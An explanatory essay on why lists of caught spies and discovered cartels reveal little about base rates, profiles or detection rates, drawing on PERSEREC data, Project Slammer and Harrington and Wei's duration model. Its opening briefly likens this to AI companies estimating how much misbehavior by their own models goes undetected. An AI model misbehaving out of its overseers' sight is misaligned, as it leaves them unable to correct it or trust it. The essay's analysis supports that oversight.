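# What caught insiders can and cannot tell us about undetected ones

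## Why does a list of caught insiders not show how common betrayal is?

An insider is someone with authorized access to an organization's secrets, money or systems who can use that access to betray it. The standard example is an intelligence officer who sells files to a foreign service. Governments and companies want to know how often this happens, but almost all the evidence concerns people whom investigators eventually identified, some after decades of spying. Insiders who were never identified appear in no dataset, and without their number nobody can say how common betrayal is or how good an organization is at finding it. AI companies now face a similar problem, since they publish misbehavior they find in their own models and have to judge how much they missed.

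The standard public record of American spies comes from the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which the US Defense Department set up in 1986 after the arrest of John Walker, a Navy radioman who had spied for 20 years. Herbig (2017), in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, analyzed the 209 people then in its database. A person enters under one of five rules:

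1. A court convicted the person of espionage, of conspiracy or attempt to commit it, or on an admission of intending to commit it.
2. Prosecutors charged the person with espionage, and the person committed suicide before the trial or sentencing was over.
3. Clear evidence of actual or attempted espionage exists, although nobody prosecuted. This takes in defectors, people who died early in an investigation, and people whom the government allowed to retire, discharged from the military, exchanged or granted immunity.
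4. Clear evidence exists and prosecutors first brought espionage-related charges, but a plea bargain ended in a lesser offense, such as mishandling classified information.
5. Prosecutors charged the person as an unregistered agent of a foreign power, and evidence exists that the person collected information and passed it on, or meant to.

These rules are fairly generous, since they include people whom no court convicted. But they all count a person only if someone in authority already had evidence against that named person and the case then reached open sources. Herbig writes that there are "undoubtedly" more cases that the government has not made public, and "still more that have not been uncovered."

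The total for any period also keeps growing after the period ends. PERSEREC's earlier reports covered 117 people in 1992, 150 in 2002 and 173 in 2008. Some of the 36 people it added after 2008 had begun spying long before then.

### From the act to the list

A spy appears in such a dataset only after someone notices that something is wrong, connects it to a person, acts on the suspicion and makes the matter public, and cases drop out at every stage.

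Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years. He memorized material at work or took notes, and when he took documents home he returned them the next morning. The FBI began looking for a spy at the State Department in 2006. It caught the couple in 2009 with an undercover agent who posed as a Cuban and invited them to become more active again. Myers said he thought that would be "fun." A couple less eager to do more might never have been caught, and so would be missing from a list of caught insiders.

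An organization can also know that it has a traitor without knowing who it is. *Cold War Spies* (Taylor and Snow, 1997), a study of 139 Americans charged with spying, reports that the FBI was searching for a Soviet agent inside the CIA by 1987. The FBI dropped the search in 1989, resumed it in 1991 and identified Aldrich Ames in March 1993. Building a case fit for trial took nearly another year.

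Some cases are never prosecuted. Until 1978, American courts often rejected evidence from wiretaps that the president or attorney general had ordered without a warrant, and the FBI grew reluctant to use it. Trials can also expose secrets. Taylor and Snow counted only people who had faced spying charges, so they left out several early ideological spies whose prosecution the government had considered too sensitive, including William Weisband of the National Security Agency (NSA). Herbig's third rule is meant to include such people, but it can cover only those about whom some information has become public.

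A case can become public years after the government learns of it. Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, and she recruited Ana Montes, who became the top Cuba specialist at the Defense Intelligence Agency. Montes told the FBI about Velazquez in 2002. Prosecutors obtained an indictment of Velazquez in 2004 and unsealed it in April 2013. During those nine years, researchers using public records could not have counted her as an indicted spy.

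Nowrasteh (2021), in *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, thinks few spies are caught without the public learning of it, because the Justice Department has good reasons to advertise its catches. Publicity deters other spies and justifies budgets. That seems right for cases that end in an indictment, but the argument is weaker when an agency lets an employee resign quietly, since there is no prosecution to advertise.

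### What the undetected cases do to the rate

The *base rate* of betrayal is the share of all insiders in a defined group and period who betray their trust, caught or not. The *detection share* is the fraction of all betrayals that anyone ever discovers. The *discovery lag* is the time from the start of a betrayal to its discovery, which may come long after the betrayal ended. For Velazquez the lag was about 19 years, and the public learned of her 11 years after that.

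Suppose that N people had the opportunity to betray, that B of them did, and that investigators caught C. The detection share is C/B, and it follows that

B/N = (C/N) ÷ (C/B)

or, in words, the rate of betrayal equals the rate of caught betrayal divided by the detection share. This is an identity, true by definition for any group, and a list of known spies supplies only C. Here is what 209 known spies would imply under different detection shares, taking the list for the moment as complete for everyone discovered:

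| Detection share | All spies | Never discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 232 | 23 |
| 50% | 418 | 209 |
| 5% | 4,180 | 3,971 |

The 209 names fit each of these totals equally well. The total also changes far more when the detection share is low. A fall in that share from 90% to 50% adds 186 spies, while a fall from 10% to 5% adds 2,090.

An estimate of the total number of spies from a public list divides the number of names by the share of all spies who are publicly known. That share is smaller than the share detected, because some discovered spies are not yet public when the dataset closes. If counterintelligence discovers half of all spies, and the public has heard of four in five of those, then 209 names represent about 520 spies, rather than the 418 that the detection share alone would give. The list also omits spies who will be caught later, such as someone who started in 2012 and whom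 the FBI will arrest in 2030.

Trends are hard to read for the same reason. More betrayal and better detection would both raise the number of people caught, and we can't tell from that number alone how much each contributed. Of Herbig's 209, 68 began spying in the 33 years from 1947 to 1979 and 74 in the 1980s, a jump from about two a year to more than seven. Americans may have become readier to spy, but Taylor and Snow give much of the credit for the successful prosecutions of the 1980s to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, under which a special court approves national security wiretaps in closed session. The attorney general approved an average of 177 warrantless taps a year between 1965 and 1974, whereas the new court approved an average of 530 a year between 1980 and 1994.

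### How many people had the opportunity?

N is also missing. The nearest official substitute is the number of people with a security clearance, the government's permission to see classified information, but no official count exists for most of the period. According to the Federation of American Scientists, an official of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) once told a House subcommittee that the government could establish whether any one person held a clearance, but that its databases had not been built to count everyone who did. The count for 2012 was 4,917,751, and it was only the third official tally ever, according to the Federation's *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. About two-thirds of Herbig's spies began before 1990, in years for which there is no official count.

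Modern counts of cleared people measure different things. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020) lists 4,243,937 people as eligible for a clearance on October 1, 2019. Only 2,949,756 of them were "in access," meaning that an agency had also briefed them into classified information. The others, many of them supporting the military, would get access if the need arose, so they probably had little to betray. *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), gives a figure of about 5.4 million for October 2022, but that includes people eligible for sensitive positions. The auditors also checked 28 statistics on the size of this population at seven agencies and found 14 inaccurate and 10 incomplete.

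The Pentagon's own series has different problems. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), it still includes some people who have left and omits four intelligence agencies, including the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency. ClearanceJobs, a trade site, reads the series as showing roughly 5.5 million eligible people in early fiscal 2026, and between 2.2 and 2.4 million in access over the last several years. Dividing by the number of people in access instead of the number eligible can therefore more than double a rate.

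Herbig's data, which end in 2015, include 209 known spies over seven decades. In fiscal 2015, 4,249,053 people held clearances, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*. Dividing the first number by the second gives about 1 in 20,000. This ratio shows that known spies over seven decades are very few compared with the cleared workforce of a single year, but it is not the probability that a clearance holder spies, or even that one spies and gets caught.

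One reason is that the list of caught offenders includes people without clearances, while the 2015 total counts only clearance holders. Sixty-two of the 209 offenders held no clearance when they began. Herbig found that 21 of these worked through an accomplice who had access, 16 passed unclassified information and 10 relied on their memory of secrets from earlier access. The offenders since 1990 include a truck driver and a pizza parlor clerk. The clearance status of nine others is unknown, which leaves 138 known clearance holders, or about 1 in 31,000 of the 2015 total.

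The other reason is turnover. The spies accumulated over 69 years, while the count of clearance holders describes one moment, and far more people have held a clearance at some time than hold one now. Suppose, for illustration, that there had been a steady 4 million holders since 1947. About 18 million people would have held a clearance if the average holder stayed for 20 years, and about 58 million if the average was five years. The 138 known spies would then be between 1 in 130,000 and 1 in 420,000 of everyone who ever had a clearance. If between 5% and 90% of spies were caught, the base rate could lie between roughly 1 in 6,400 and 1 in 380,000. The range is sixtyfold even though the tenure assumptions are not extreme and the number of caught spies is held fixed.

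### A rate built on identified spies

Nowrasteh avoids the problem of turnover by computing an annual rate for the whole population. He counted 1,485 people whom the government had identified as spies on American soil between 1990 and 2019, of whom 583 were born in the United States and 890 abroad. For each group, he added up the resident population over the 30 years, including temporary visitors for the foreign-born, and divided by the number of spies. The annual chance that a native-born American committed espionage or a related crime and was identified was about 1 in 13.1 million, compared with about 1 in 2.2 million for a foreign-born person.

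The numerator and denominator are both broad. The denominator includes children and everyone else who has never had access to secrets. The numerator includes 815 people who violated the Arms Export Control Act, including 281 whose violations benefited people in Mexico who were probably drug cartel members or other criminals. Nowrasteh says he preferred overcounting to undercounting. He describes his result as the chance of spying *and* being identified, and warns that the identified spies "could bear little resemblance to the population of total spies."

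Foreign-born people were about six times as likely as native-born people to be identified as spies. They were six times as likely to spy only if investigators caught the same share of spies in both groups. If investigators caught 60% of foreign-born spies and 10% of native-born ones, the two groups would have spied at the same rate. Nobody has shown a gap that large, but there are reasons to expect some gap. In 2018 the Justice Department started a program to find and prosecute Chinese espionage, and Nowrasteh himself suspects that amateur Chinese spies are easier to catch than trained professionals.

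### Two ways to misread the list

The most common mistake is to treat the number caught as the total, and careful scholars make it in passing. Taylor and Snow state on their first page that their data exclude undetected traitors. A page later they write that "fewer than .001 per cent" of people with access to classified information "ever commit treason." That could well be true of people who faced charges, because 139 people are 0.001% of 13.9 million, and more Americans than that may have had access since the 1940s. But it is true of everyone who commits treason only if hardly anyone got away with it.

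The fact that thousands of hidden spies could exist does not show that they do. The list is consistent with 5% of spies being caught, or 90%. The claim that 4,000 American spies went undiscovered implies that only about 5% were caught, and it needs evidence as much as an official's claim that nearly all spies get caught. The list gives only a minimum number of spies, and even that is slightly uncertain, because prosecutors under pressure to find spies may bring marginal cases. The share who are caught can in principle be estimated, as economists have done for corporate fraud, but they needed information from outside the record of known frauds.

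## Do caught insiders resemble those who were never caught?

Governments study known spies to learn what a spy is like, and use the results to decide whom to hire, watch or question. This works only if investigators are about equally likely to catch every kind of spy. If they catch some kinds more easily, those kinds will make up a larger share of caught spies than of all spies. The size of the distortion follows from the definition of the detection share:

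share of caught spies with a trait = share of all spies with the trait × (detection share for spies with the trait ÷ detection share for all spies)

Carelessness is the obvious example of a trait that makes insiders easier to catch. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) mentions Michael Tobias, a sailor who stole cryptographic code cards in the 1980s and phoned the US Secret Service to try to sell them back. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 spies are careless, and that investigators catch 80% of them but only 10% of the other 800. They catch 160 careless spies and 80 careful ones. Careless spies then make up two-thirds of those caught, but only a fifth of all spies and about 5% of the 760 who escape. Gathering ten times as many cases in the same way would not help, because two-thirds of the spies in them would still be careless.

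### Who spied, or who was easy to catch?

PERSEREC calls a spy "intercepted" if the authorities stopped the person before any information changed hands. Herbig gives the figures by the period in which people began spying:

| Began spying | Known spies | Intercepted | Passed information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 6 (9%) | 62 |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 29 (39%) | 45 |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 19 (28%) | 48 |

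She attributes the 1980s figure to younger enlisted volunteers who hoped to make some money and usually failed. An earlier comparison by Herbig and Wiskoff, of 39 intercepted spies with 111 who had passed information, fits that account. The intercepted spies had a median age of 24, compared with 34 for the others. Seventy percent of them were in the military, compared with 41% of the others, and 92% were volunteers, compared with 53%.

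Volunteers are easy to intercept because they have to find a buyer, and the FBI watches the embassies where many of them look for one. In the 1980s, 39% of known spies began by contacting a foreign embassy, up from 26% in the earlier group. Recruits usually don't have to look, because the person who chose them already has a buyer. In the 2002 data, 51 of the 54 recruits passed information.

Wood and Wiskoff (1992), in *Americans Who Spied Against Their Country Since World War II*, offered two "equally likely" explanations for why more young servicemen were caught trying to spy in the 1980s. Either more of them tried, or the FBI got better at stopping them. Interceptions account for only about half of the rise in known spies per year. The number who began spying each year and passed information also rose, from just under two to 4.5, and better interception cannot explain that. A greater readiness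 to prosecute could explain part of it, because it would make more cases public, both of intercepted spies and of those who passed information. Probably more people tried to spy and more of them got caught.

Prosecution policy had shaped the profile of known spies before. From 1954 to 1976, a secret agreement with the Justice Department let the CIA alone decide whether to refer an employee accused of a crime, including espionage. Of the 22 people prosecuted for spying between 1950 and 1965, 14 were servicemen or civilians working for the armed forces, so a profile based on those cases would have pointed to the military. Only five were civilians from what Herbig and Wiskoff class as intelligence agencies, and none of them came from the CIA. Herbig and Wiskoff think the KGB was concentrating on military personnel overseas, but they also blame the agreement for the scarcity of intelligence officers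 among those prosecuted.

The 39% is also a share of known spies, not of everyone who tried. If another 74 people began spying in the 1980s and nobody ever discovered them, the authorities intercepted 29 of 148, or about 20%.

Some differences between groups of known spies are so large that undetected cases are unlikely to account for them. Investigators intercepted 36 of the 94 known volunteers in the 2002 data (38%), but only three of the 54 recruits (6%). For the two rates to be equal among all spies, about 550 more volunteers would have to have passed secrets undetected, while no recruits did. That is hard to believe, so volunteers were probably easier to stop at the first attempt.

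The figures on motive are less robust. Taylor and Snow found that money was the main motive in 55.4% of their cases, which included people arrested before they received any payment. In Herbig and Wiskoff's data, money was at least one motive for 87% of the intercepted spies but 63% of those who passed information. Divided loyalties, which include both ideology and attachment to another country, were a motive for 5% of the intercepted spies and 28% of those who passed information. Including intercepted spies therefore makes money look like a more common motive. Spies who were never caught may be more like those who passed information, since they also got past the first attempt, but everyone in that group was eventually found out. Spies who take no payment also leave no bank deposits for investigators to find.

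### Links that exist only among the caught

Selection can also create a connection between two unrelated traits. Imagine 1,000 spies, half of them in debt and half of them heavy drinkers, with no link between the two, so that 250 have both problems, 250 have only debt, 250 only drink heavily, and 250 have neither problem. Suppose security officers catch 60% of the spies with both problems but only 10% of the rest, because they usually act only when they see two warning signs. They catch 150 spies with both problems and 25 from each of the other groups. Among the caught spies, 86% of those in debt drink heavily, compared with 50% of the others. An analyst who studied only the caught spies would see a link between debt and drinking that does not exist among spies in general.

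The false link can run the other way. If debt or heavy drinking alone gives a spy a 50% chance of being caught, and both together give only 60%, then 55% of the caught debtors drink heavily, compared with 83% of the caught non-debtors, so debt seems to protect against heavy drinking. The link disappears only if each trait multiplies the chance of capture by the same factor whether or not the other is present. Statisticians call this false link Berkson's bias, after a physician who noticed that two unrelated diseases can appear connected among hospital patients because each disease sends people to the hospital.

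Of the 40 spies in Herbig and Wiskoff's data known to have used illegal drugs, 15 (38%) also had alcohol problems, compared with 23% of the other 110. Drug users in general may be more likely to have alcohol problems. It may also be that spies with both habits were easier to notice, or that reporters found out more about some spies than about others.

### The colleagues who stayed loyal

Even with a complete list of spies, we could identify warning signs only by comparing the spies' traits with those of people who had the same access and did not spy. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of their 150 spies had shown at least one of the behaviors or conditions that count against an applicant for a security clearance, such as heavy drinking, money trouble or foreign ties. They could not tell whether this differs from the rate in the cleared workforce. They also found that 27% had gone through a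 personal crisis, such as a divorce or a death, in the months before they turned to espionage, but noted that most people have upsets in any eight-month period.

They report that 39% of spies had "debts that generated willingness to sell data." This variable cannot have a comparison group, because a loyal employee with identical debts would, by definition, not have debts of that kind. Coders could identify such debts only because they already knew the person had spied.

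When researchers do compare caught spies with other people, they tend to omit the figure for the other group or choose the wrong group. Fischer writes in *Treason 101* that 39% of arrested spies had foreign relatives, which is "substantially higher" than among cleared staff in general, but he gives no figure for the staff. Naturalized citizens made up 17% of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied and 3.8% of the US population, but the relevant comparison is with people who had access to secrets.

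The public literature on spies contains almost no studies with a proper comparison group. PERSEREC's reports compare spies with other spies, and so do the five earlier statistical studies that Herbig and Wiskoff review, at least as they describe them. One of the five, a study of 23 Air Force cases, concluded that many of the men had spied because they had the chance, and not because they differed much from their colleagues, but this was an informal judgment. A partial exception, which covers insiders more broadly, is a pilot run by the developers of a risk score called the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk. Past offenders scored higher on average than employees in good standing. That is encouraging, but the offenders had all been caught, and a person scoring an old case from its file is likely to know the outcome.

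Comparing caught spies with loyal colleagues does not remove the first bias. In the earlier example, 20% of all spies were careless, but 67% of caught spies were. If 20% of loyal employees are also careless, even a perfectly conducted study would find carelessness more than three times as common among caught spies as among loyal employees, although spies as a whole are no more careless than loyal employees.

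The missing comparison matters even more because spies are so rare. Lang (2022), in *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats*, compares just over 200 convicted spies with more than 20 million people who held clearances over the same period. That is about 1 in 100,000, though some of the spies had no clearance. He concludes that nobody can build a valid predictive model of such rare and complex events. If spies were twice as likely as their colleagues to have serious debts, a debtor's chance of being a known spy would be about 1 in 50,000. If investigators found only 5% of spies, and the undiscovered ones had debts just as often, a debtor's chance of being a spy, caught or not, would be about 1 in 2,500, so nearly all debtors would still be loyal.

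### Interviews in prison

Between 1983 and 1998, a joint research program of US intelligence agencies, Project Slammer, interviewed convicted spies to better understand the causes of espionage. The original proposal, the CIA's *Understanding Espionage* (2010), released decades after it was written, sets out how the agencies would choose their subjects. Each spy had to have been caught, tried and convicted, with all appeals exhausted. Agencies would nominate cases, and a working group would pick recent ones that seemed typical, because sensational cases might be too rare to be useful for prediction. The spies selected then had to agree to be interviewed.

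Each of these steps excluded people. Defectors, suicides and spies whom the government quietly let go could not take part, and the working group had to judge what was typical from the caught cases it already knew. Fischer reports in *Espionage* that thirty offenders had agreed to take part by the time he wrote, and that some others were unwilling to talk. Each participant spent several hours in psychological tests and interviews, which the team videotaped.

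The designers expected some felons to lie, so they planned to check the accounts with spouses, friends and co-workers. They also wanted to compare each subject's new test results with any from when the subject was first hired. This could show how the person had changed, although prison might have caused some of the change. The proposal includes no plan to interview loyal employees in similar circumstances. Herbig and Wiskoff report that the agencies suspended the project because interviewers had asked subjects different questions, under different conditions and without rigorous definitions.

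The selection matters most where the project drew lessons about security. The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project Slammer Interim Progress Report* (1990), based at that point only on men, most of them volunteers, calls the polygraph the most consistently effective measure and says the subjects saw other security procedures only as inconveniences. But anyone those procedures deterred never became a spy and so was never interviewed. Spies who beat the polygraph and were never caught are also missing from the interviews, which therefore can't establish whether the polygraph works better than the other procedures.

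The same report says that subjects almost always thought of spying only after they had reached a position of trust. Lang likewise writes that, of more than 200 convicted spies, all but Ana Montes seem to have joined the government without malicious intent, and uses this to argue for continuous vetting. Herbig and Wiskoff name another exception, Edward Buchanan, who admitted joining the Air Force planning to sell secrets. Continuous vetting may well be a good idea, but the cases of convicted spies are weak evidence that deliberate infiltrators are rare. Hiring checks may turn some infiltrators away, and a foreign service would presumably train the rest to avoid attention.

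### What a caught spy can still prove

A single case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. At least six of the spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied obtained or kept a clearance while they were spying. James Clark had been spying for about ten years when he received a Secret clearance in 1986, after lying about his involvement in radical groups, and the Army reaffirmed the clearance in 1992. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations despite a lavish lifestyle that he explained with conflicting stories. However unusual Clark and Hall may have been, their cases prove that background checks can miss an active spy, though not how often this happens.

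Known cases also expose particular security faults, which are worth fixing whether or not the spy was typical. Randy Jeffries, a messenger at a Washington stenography firm, had the job of tearing up classified testimony and putting it in a dumpster in an open alley. He took some of it home and offered it to the Soviets. The case revealed that the firm had lied to government auditors about its security, and the auditors changed their procedures.

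The conclusion that spies are varied also holds despite the bias. Herbig and Wiskoff decline to draw up a profile because they find "no typical spy" in their data. Adding undiscovered spies could not make the group less varied, since everyone already in it would remain. Proportions are less reliable. Lang cites a finding that 73% of insiders who removed sensitive material used no technology to do it, and often just hid papers in a bag or their clothes. People can certainly walk out with secrets in a briefcase, but the 73% would be too high if guards catch people carrying papers more often than network monitoring catches people downloading files, and too low if the reverse is true.

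The bias does the most harm when caught spies become the standard for judging everyone else. CREST's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security*, from a British research center, describes software that rates an employee on the Critical Pathway and compares the result with "known bad" scores. A high score means that the employee resembles insiders who were caught. If security staff then look hardest at high scorers, their next catches will tend to resemble the old ones, which will make the score seem accurate. Investigating some people at random would prevent this feedback loop and turn up some spies whom nobody suspected. Research that Herbig and Wiskoff cite already favored random reinvestigations over predictable ones.

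## Do long delays before discovery show that detection is weak?

A list of caught insiders usually shows how long each one went undetected. Kendall Myers spied for 30 years and John Walker for 20, and such cases seem to show that counterintelligence is bad at finding spies. Economists have examined the same inference for price-fixing cartels, groups of competing companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. As with spies, the authorities know only about the cartels they discover. In most studies, discovered cartels had lasted five to seven years on average, and many economists used such averages to estimate how likely the authorities were to catch a cartel.

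In *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us*, Harrington and Wei (2017) showed that we cannot conclude that detection is weak just because discovered cartels had lasted a long time. They modeled how secret cartels begin, end and are discovered. They suggest that the model could also apply to drug gangs and counterfeiting rings, and its mathematics does not depend on the crime being price-fixing.

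### How conspiracies end

In the model, a conspiracy ends when it collapses by itself, for instance because one company starts to undercut the others, or when the authorities discover it. Let λ (lambda) be the chance that an active conspiracy collapses by itself in a given year. Let ρ (rho) be the *yearly discovery chance*, the chance that the authorities discover an active conspiracy in a given year. Suppose for now that λ and ρ are the same for every conspiracy and in every year.

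A conspiracy survives a year only if it escapes both fates, which has a probability of (1 − λ)(1 − ρ). The chance that it ends in that year, d, is therefore

d = 1 − (1 − λ)(1 − ρ) = λ + ρ − λρ

The *duration* of a conspiracy is the time from its start to its end, whatever ended it. To last exactly t years, a conspiracy must survive t − 1 years and then end, which has a probability of d(1 − d)ᵗ⁻¹. Multiplying each possible duration by its probability and adding up the results gives the average:

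mean duration = d × [1 + 2(1 − d) + 3(1 − d)² + …] = d × 1/d² = 1/d = 1/(λ + ρ − λρ)

If 10% of active conspiracies end each year, for example, they last ten years on average.

This average covers all conspiracies, including those that nobody ever discovers. Harrington and Wei found that when λ and ρ are the same for all conspiracies, discovered and undiscovered ones last equally long on average. Some economists had expected discovered cartels to end sooner, because discovery cuts them off. Others had expected them to last longer, because a cartel that falls apart within months may never attract attention.

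To see why, suppose a bag holds 90 white balls, nine red ones and one black one. Once a year someone draws a ball and puts it back. White means the conspiracy goes on, red means the authorities discover it, and black means it collapses. The first ball that isn't white comes up after ten draws on average. Whether that ball is red or black doesn't depend on how many white balls came before it, so conspiracies that are discovered last as long, on average, as those that collapse. Discovery and collapse both cut short conspiracies that would otherwise have gone on.

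The algebra gives the same result. The model also allows for discovery in the year of a collapse, perhaps because a former member confesses, and β (beta) is the chance of that. Among conspiracies that end after t years, the share that the authorities discover is

[(1 − λ)ρ + λβ] ÷ d

and t does not appear in it. The authorities discover the same share of the conspiracies that end after one year as of those that end after 20. As far as duration is concerned, the discovered cases are then a representative sample of all cases.

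### Good and bad detection can produce the same durations

If the bag instead holds nine black balls and one red one, the average wait is still ten years, but the authorities discover only about a tenth of the conspiracies instead of nine-tenths. Here are the same two situations in Harrington and Wei's model, assuming that a conspiracy that has just collapsed is as likely to come to light as an active one (β = ρ). The share that the authorities discover is then ρ/d.

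| | Good detection | Poor detection |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of collapse (λ) | 1% | 9% |
| Yearly discovery chance (ρ) | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Mean duration, discovered cases | 10 years | 10 years |
| Discovered cases that lasted over 20 years | 12% | 12% |
| Never discovered | 9% | 89% |

Suppose an agency has a list of 110 discovered conspiracies that lasted ten years on average. If detection was good, there were about 121 conspiracies in all, and the agency missed 11. If detection was poor, there were about 1,000, and it missed about 890. The durations on the list would look the same either way.

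A longer list of discovered conspiracies would not help, because durations show only how quickly the number of cases falls as duration increases. In both columns of the table, for every 100 discovered conspiracies that lasted a given number of years, there are 90 that lasted a year longer. That ratio estimates (1 − λ)(1 − ρ), the chance of surviving a year, and a single number cannot determine both λ and ρ. Harrington and Wei conclude that the share of cartels that escape discovery could be anything from almost none to almost all.

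Durations do limit how high the yearly chance of discovery can be, though. It cannot be larger than d, so if the average duration is ten years, the chance is at most 10%. Long durations are therefore good evidence that detection is slow, but not that most conspirators get away with it, because even at a 9% chance per year, nearly everyone who never stops will eventually be caught. Short durations don't show that detection is good, either. If conspiracies last two years on average, the authorities may be catching most of them, or most may be falling apart before anyone notices.

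### How a ceiling became the chance of getting caught

The most influential estimate of this kind comes from Bryant and Eckard (1991), in *Price Fixing*. From the durations of 184 cartels that the US Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 1988, they estimated that the chance of a federal indictment in a given year was "at most" between 13% and 17%. They assumed that only discovery can end a cartel, so they estimated d, which equals the yearly discovery chance only if cartels never collapse by themselves.

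Later writers dropped the "at most." Harrington and Wei mention an analysis of European fines that assumed a 15% chance each year that a cartel would pay a penalty, and a laboratory experiment in which participants who chose to discuss prices faced a 15% chance of a fine. A law review article stated that only 13% to 17% of American cartels "are detected," which treats a yearly chance as the share of cartels that are ever caught. In a brief to a US appeals court, a group of economists and professors cited Bryant and Eckard to support the claim that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected. Harrington and Wei acknowledge that Harrington made the same mistake in a 2014 paper.

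The mistake matters because governments use the number to set fines. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, explain that to deter companies, a fine must be at least the yearly illegal profit divided by the yearly chance of discovery. At 15%, the fine must be nearly seven times the yearly profit. But 15% is a ceiling, and may include cartels that collapsed by themselves. If the true chance of discovery is 5%, the fine must be 20 times the yearly profit, and a government that relies on the 15% figure will set it too low.

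García-Verdugo and colleagues applied Bryant and Eckard's method to Spain and got 10.7%. They correctly say that the method estimates the chance that a cartel ends for any reason, and they present their figure as an upper limit on detection. *Maximum Likelihood and Bayesian Estimation of Detection Probabilities*, a study of cartels discovered between 2011 and 2016, interprets its estimate of about 15% in the same way.

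Galano and García Oré (2026) are less consistent in *Probability of Cartel Detection*, a study of 44 cartels that the Peruvian competition authority had punished. From the cartels' average duration of 3.5 years, they calculated a yearly figure of 25%, with a range of 18% to 31%. They describe this as an upper bound and warn against using it to compare how well different countries enforce their laws. But they call it a detection probability throughout, and they write that if most observed cartels are short-lived, "this suggests a high probability of detection." They also credit Harrington and Wei with "disentangling" collapse from detection. Harrington and Wei separate the two in their theory, but one of their main results is that duration data can't separate them.

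The problem is clearest where Galano and García Oré compare two legal regimes. They estimate a 61% chance of detection per year for cartels punished under Peru's first competition law, when price-fixers could also face criminal prosecution, and 17% for those punished under the law that replaced it in 2008. They first take this to mean that the authority was more likely to detect cartels under the older law, but then concede that there is a "mechanical link," because the cartels punished under that law were much shorter and the model assigns higher detection probabilities to shorter cartels. These cartels may have been shorter because the threat of prison made them break up sooner, or because the authority could prove only a short period of collusion. A detection rate of 61% would also be surprising because no company confessed in return for leniency while the older law was in force.

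The suggestion that Peru's fines are too low is better supported. In the cases that could be checked, the authority had assumed a detection probability of 54% on average. If the true chance is at most 25%, the fines are too small, and any cartels that collapsed by themselves strengthen the point. But this comparison holds only if the authority's 54% is also a yearly chance, not the chance of ever catching the cartel.

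### When some conspiracies are easier to catch

So far we have assumed that every conspiracy has the same λ and ρ. In reality, some cartels have more members who might talk, or sell to industrial customers who watch prices closely, and some are more prone to quarrels. When λ or ρ differs between cartels, the discovered cases are no longer a representative sample, and the direction of the error depends on which of the two varies.

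Suppose first that only the discovery chance varies. All conspiracies collapse at a rate of 10% a year, but half of them face a yearly discovery chance of 30% and the other half 2%. The first group lasts 2.7 years on average and the second 8.5 years, so the average for all conspiracies is 5.6 years. The authorities discover 81% of the first group but only 17% of the second. Most discovered cases are therefore short, and their average length is 3.7 years.

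Suppose instead that all conspiracies have a 10% chance of being discovered each year, but half of them collapse at a rate of 30% a year and the other half at 2%. The two groups last 2.7 and 8.5 years on average, as before. This time the authorities discover 27% of the fragile conspiracies and 85% of the stable ones, and those they discover lasted 7.1 years on average. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Harrington explained that a very stable cartel lasts so long that the authorities get many chances to find it, while many short-lived cartels collapse before they are found.

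Known cases understate how long conspiracies last on average if some conspiracies are easier to discover than others, and overstate it if some are more stable than others. If both vary, the errors partly cancel. Harrington and Wei calculated the error for 81 combinations of assumptions, in which the average chances of collapse and of discovery ran from 5% to 15% a year and the differences between cartels ranged from slight to large. In most of them, the average duration of discovered cartels was within 20% of the true average. The largest error was an overestimate of about 34%, which occurred when cartels often collapsed, differed greatly in stability, and were all about equally hard to discover. The results were similar when the cartels most likely to collapse were also the most likely to be discovered.

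They then applied the model to 224 American cartels that started between 1960 and 1985 and that the Justice Department later caught. They began with a wide range of possible values for the average chances and for how much cartels differ, and gave more weight to the values that made the observed durations likely. The discovered cartels lasted 5.8 years on average. The estimated average for all cartels, including those never caught, was between about 5.3 and 6.8 years. The estimated chance that a cartel ended in a given year, by collapse or discovery, was 17.4%, close to the older estimates. Harrington said in the interview that the small size of the bias surprised him most.

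The data in this study establish only that cartels end at a rate of about 17% a year, through collapse and discovery combined. Its central estimates are 8.8% a year for collapse and 9.2% for discovery, but they are nearly equal because the study started with the same assumptions about both. Many other splits fit the data just as well, so these estimates are not evidence that the authorities catch about half of all cartels.

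The long-lived cartels were especially informative. When Harrington and Wei left out the 43 that had lasted more than ten years, the remaining data barely changed their starting assumptions. By contrast, using only every second starting year made little difference, though it cut the sample nearly in half. Long durations help us learn how fast conspiracies end and how much they differ, but they can't show what share escapes detection.

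The finding of a small bias depends on an assumption that is more doubtful for spies than for cartels. Harrington and Wei assume that cartels' chances of discovery vary smoothly around an average of at least 2.5% a year. That excludes a separate group of cartels that nobody could ever catch. Data on how long discovered cartels lasted could not reveal such a group, however large it was, because none of its members would be in the data. The assumption is fairly reasonable for cartels, because every cartel has customers who may notice the prices, but a spy who memorizes documents and takes no money may leave nothing comparable to notice.

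We need other evidence to separate collapse from discovery. One approach, capture–recapture, uses companies that the authorities have caught more than once. Another uses conspiracies that nobody was trying to stop. Finland once allowed cartels if they registered with the government, and Harrington and Wei cite an estimate that legal Finnish manufacturing cartels ended at a rate of 4% a year. If illegal American cartels had collapsed just as rarely, the yearly chance of discovery would have to be about 14% to make up the total of 17.4%, and the authorities would have caught about 80% of them. That share is probably too high, because illegal cartels probably collapse more often than legal ones, whose members can meet openly and needn't worry that one of them will go to the police. Still, even a rough outside estimate of λ narrows the answer, which more data on durations can't do.

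### Spies who stop and are found much later

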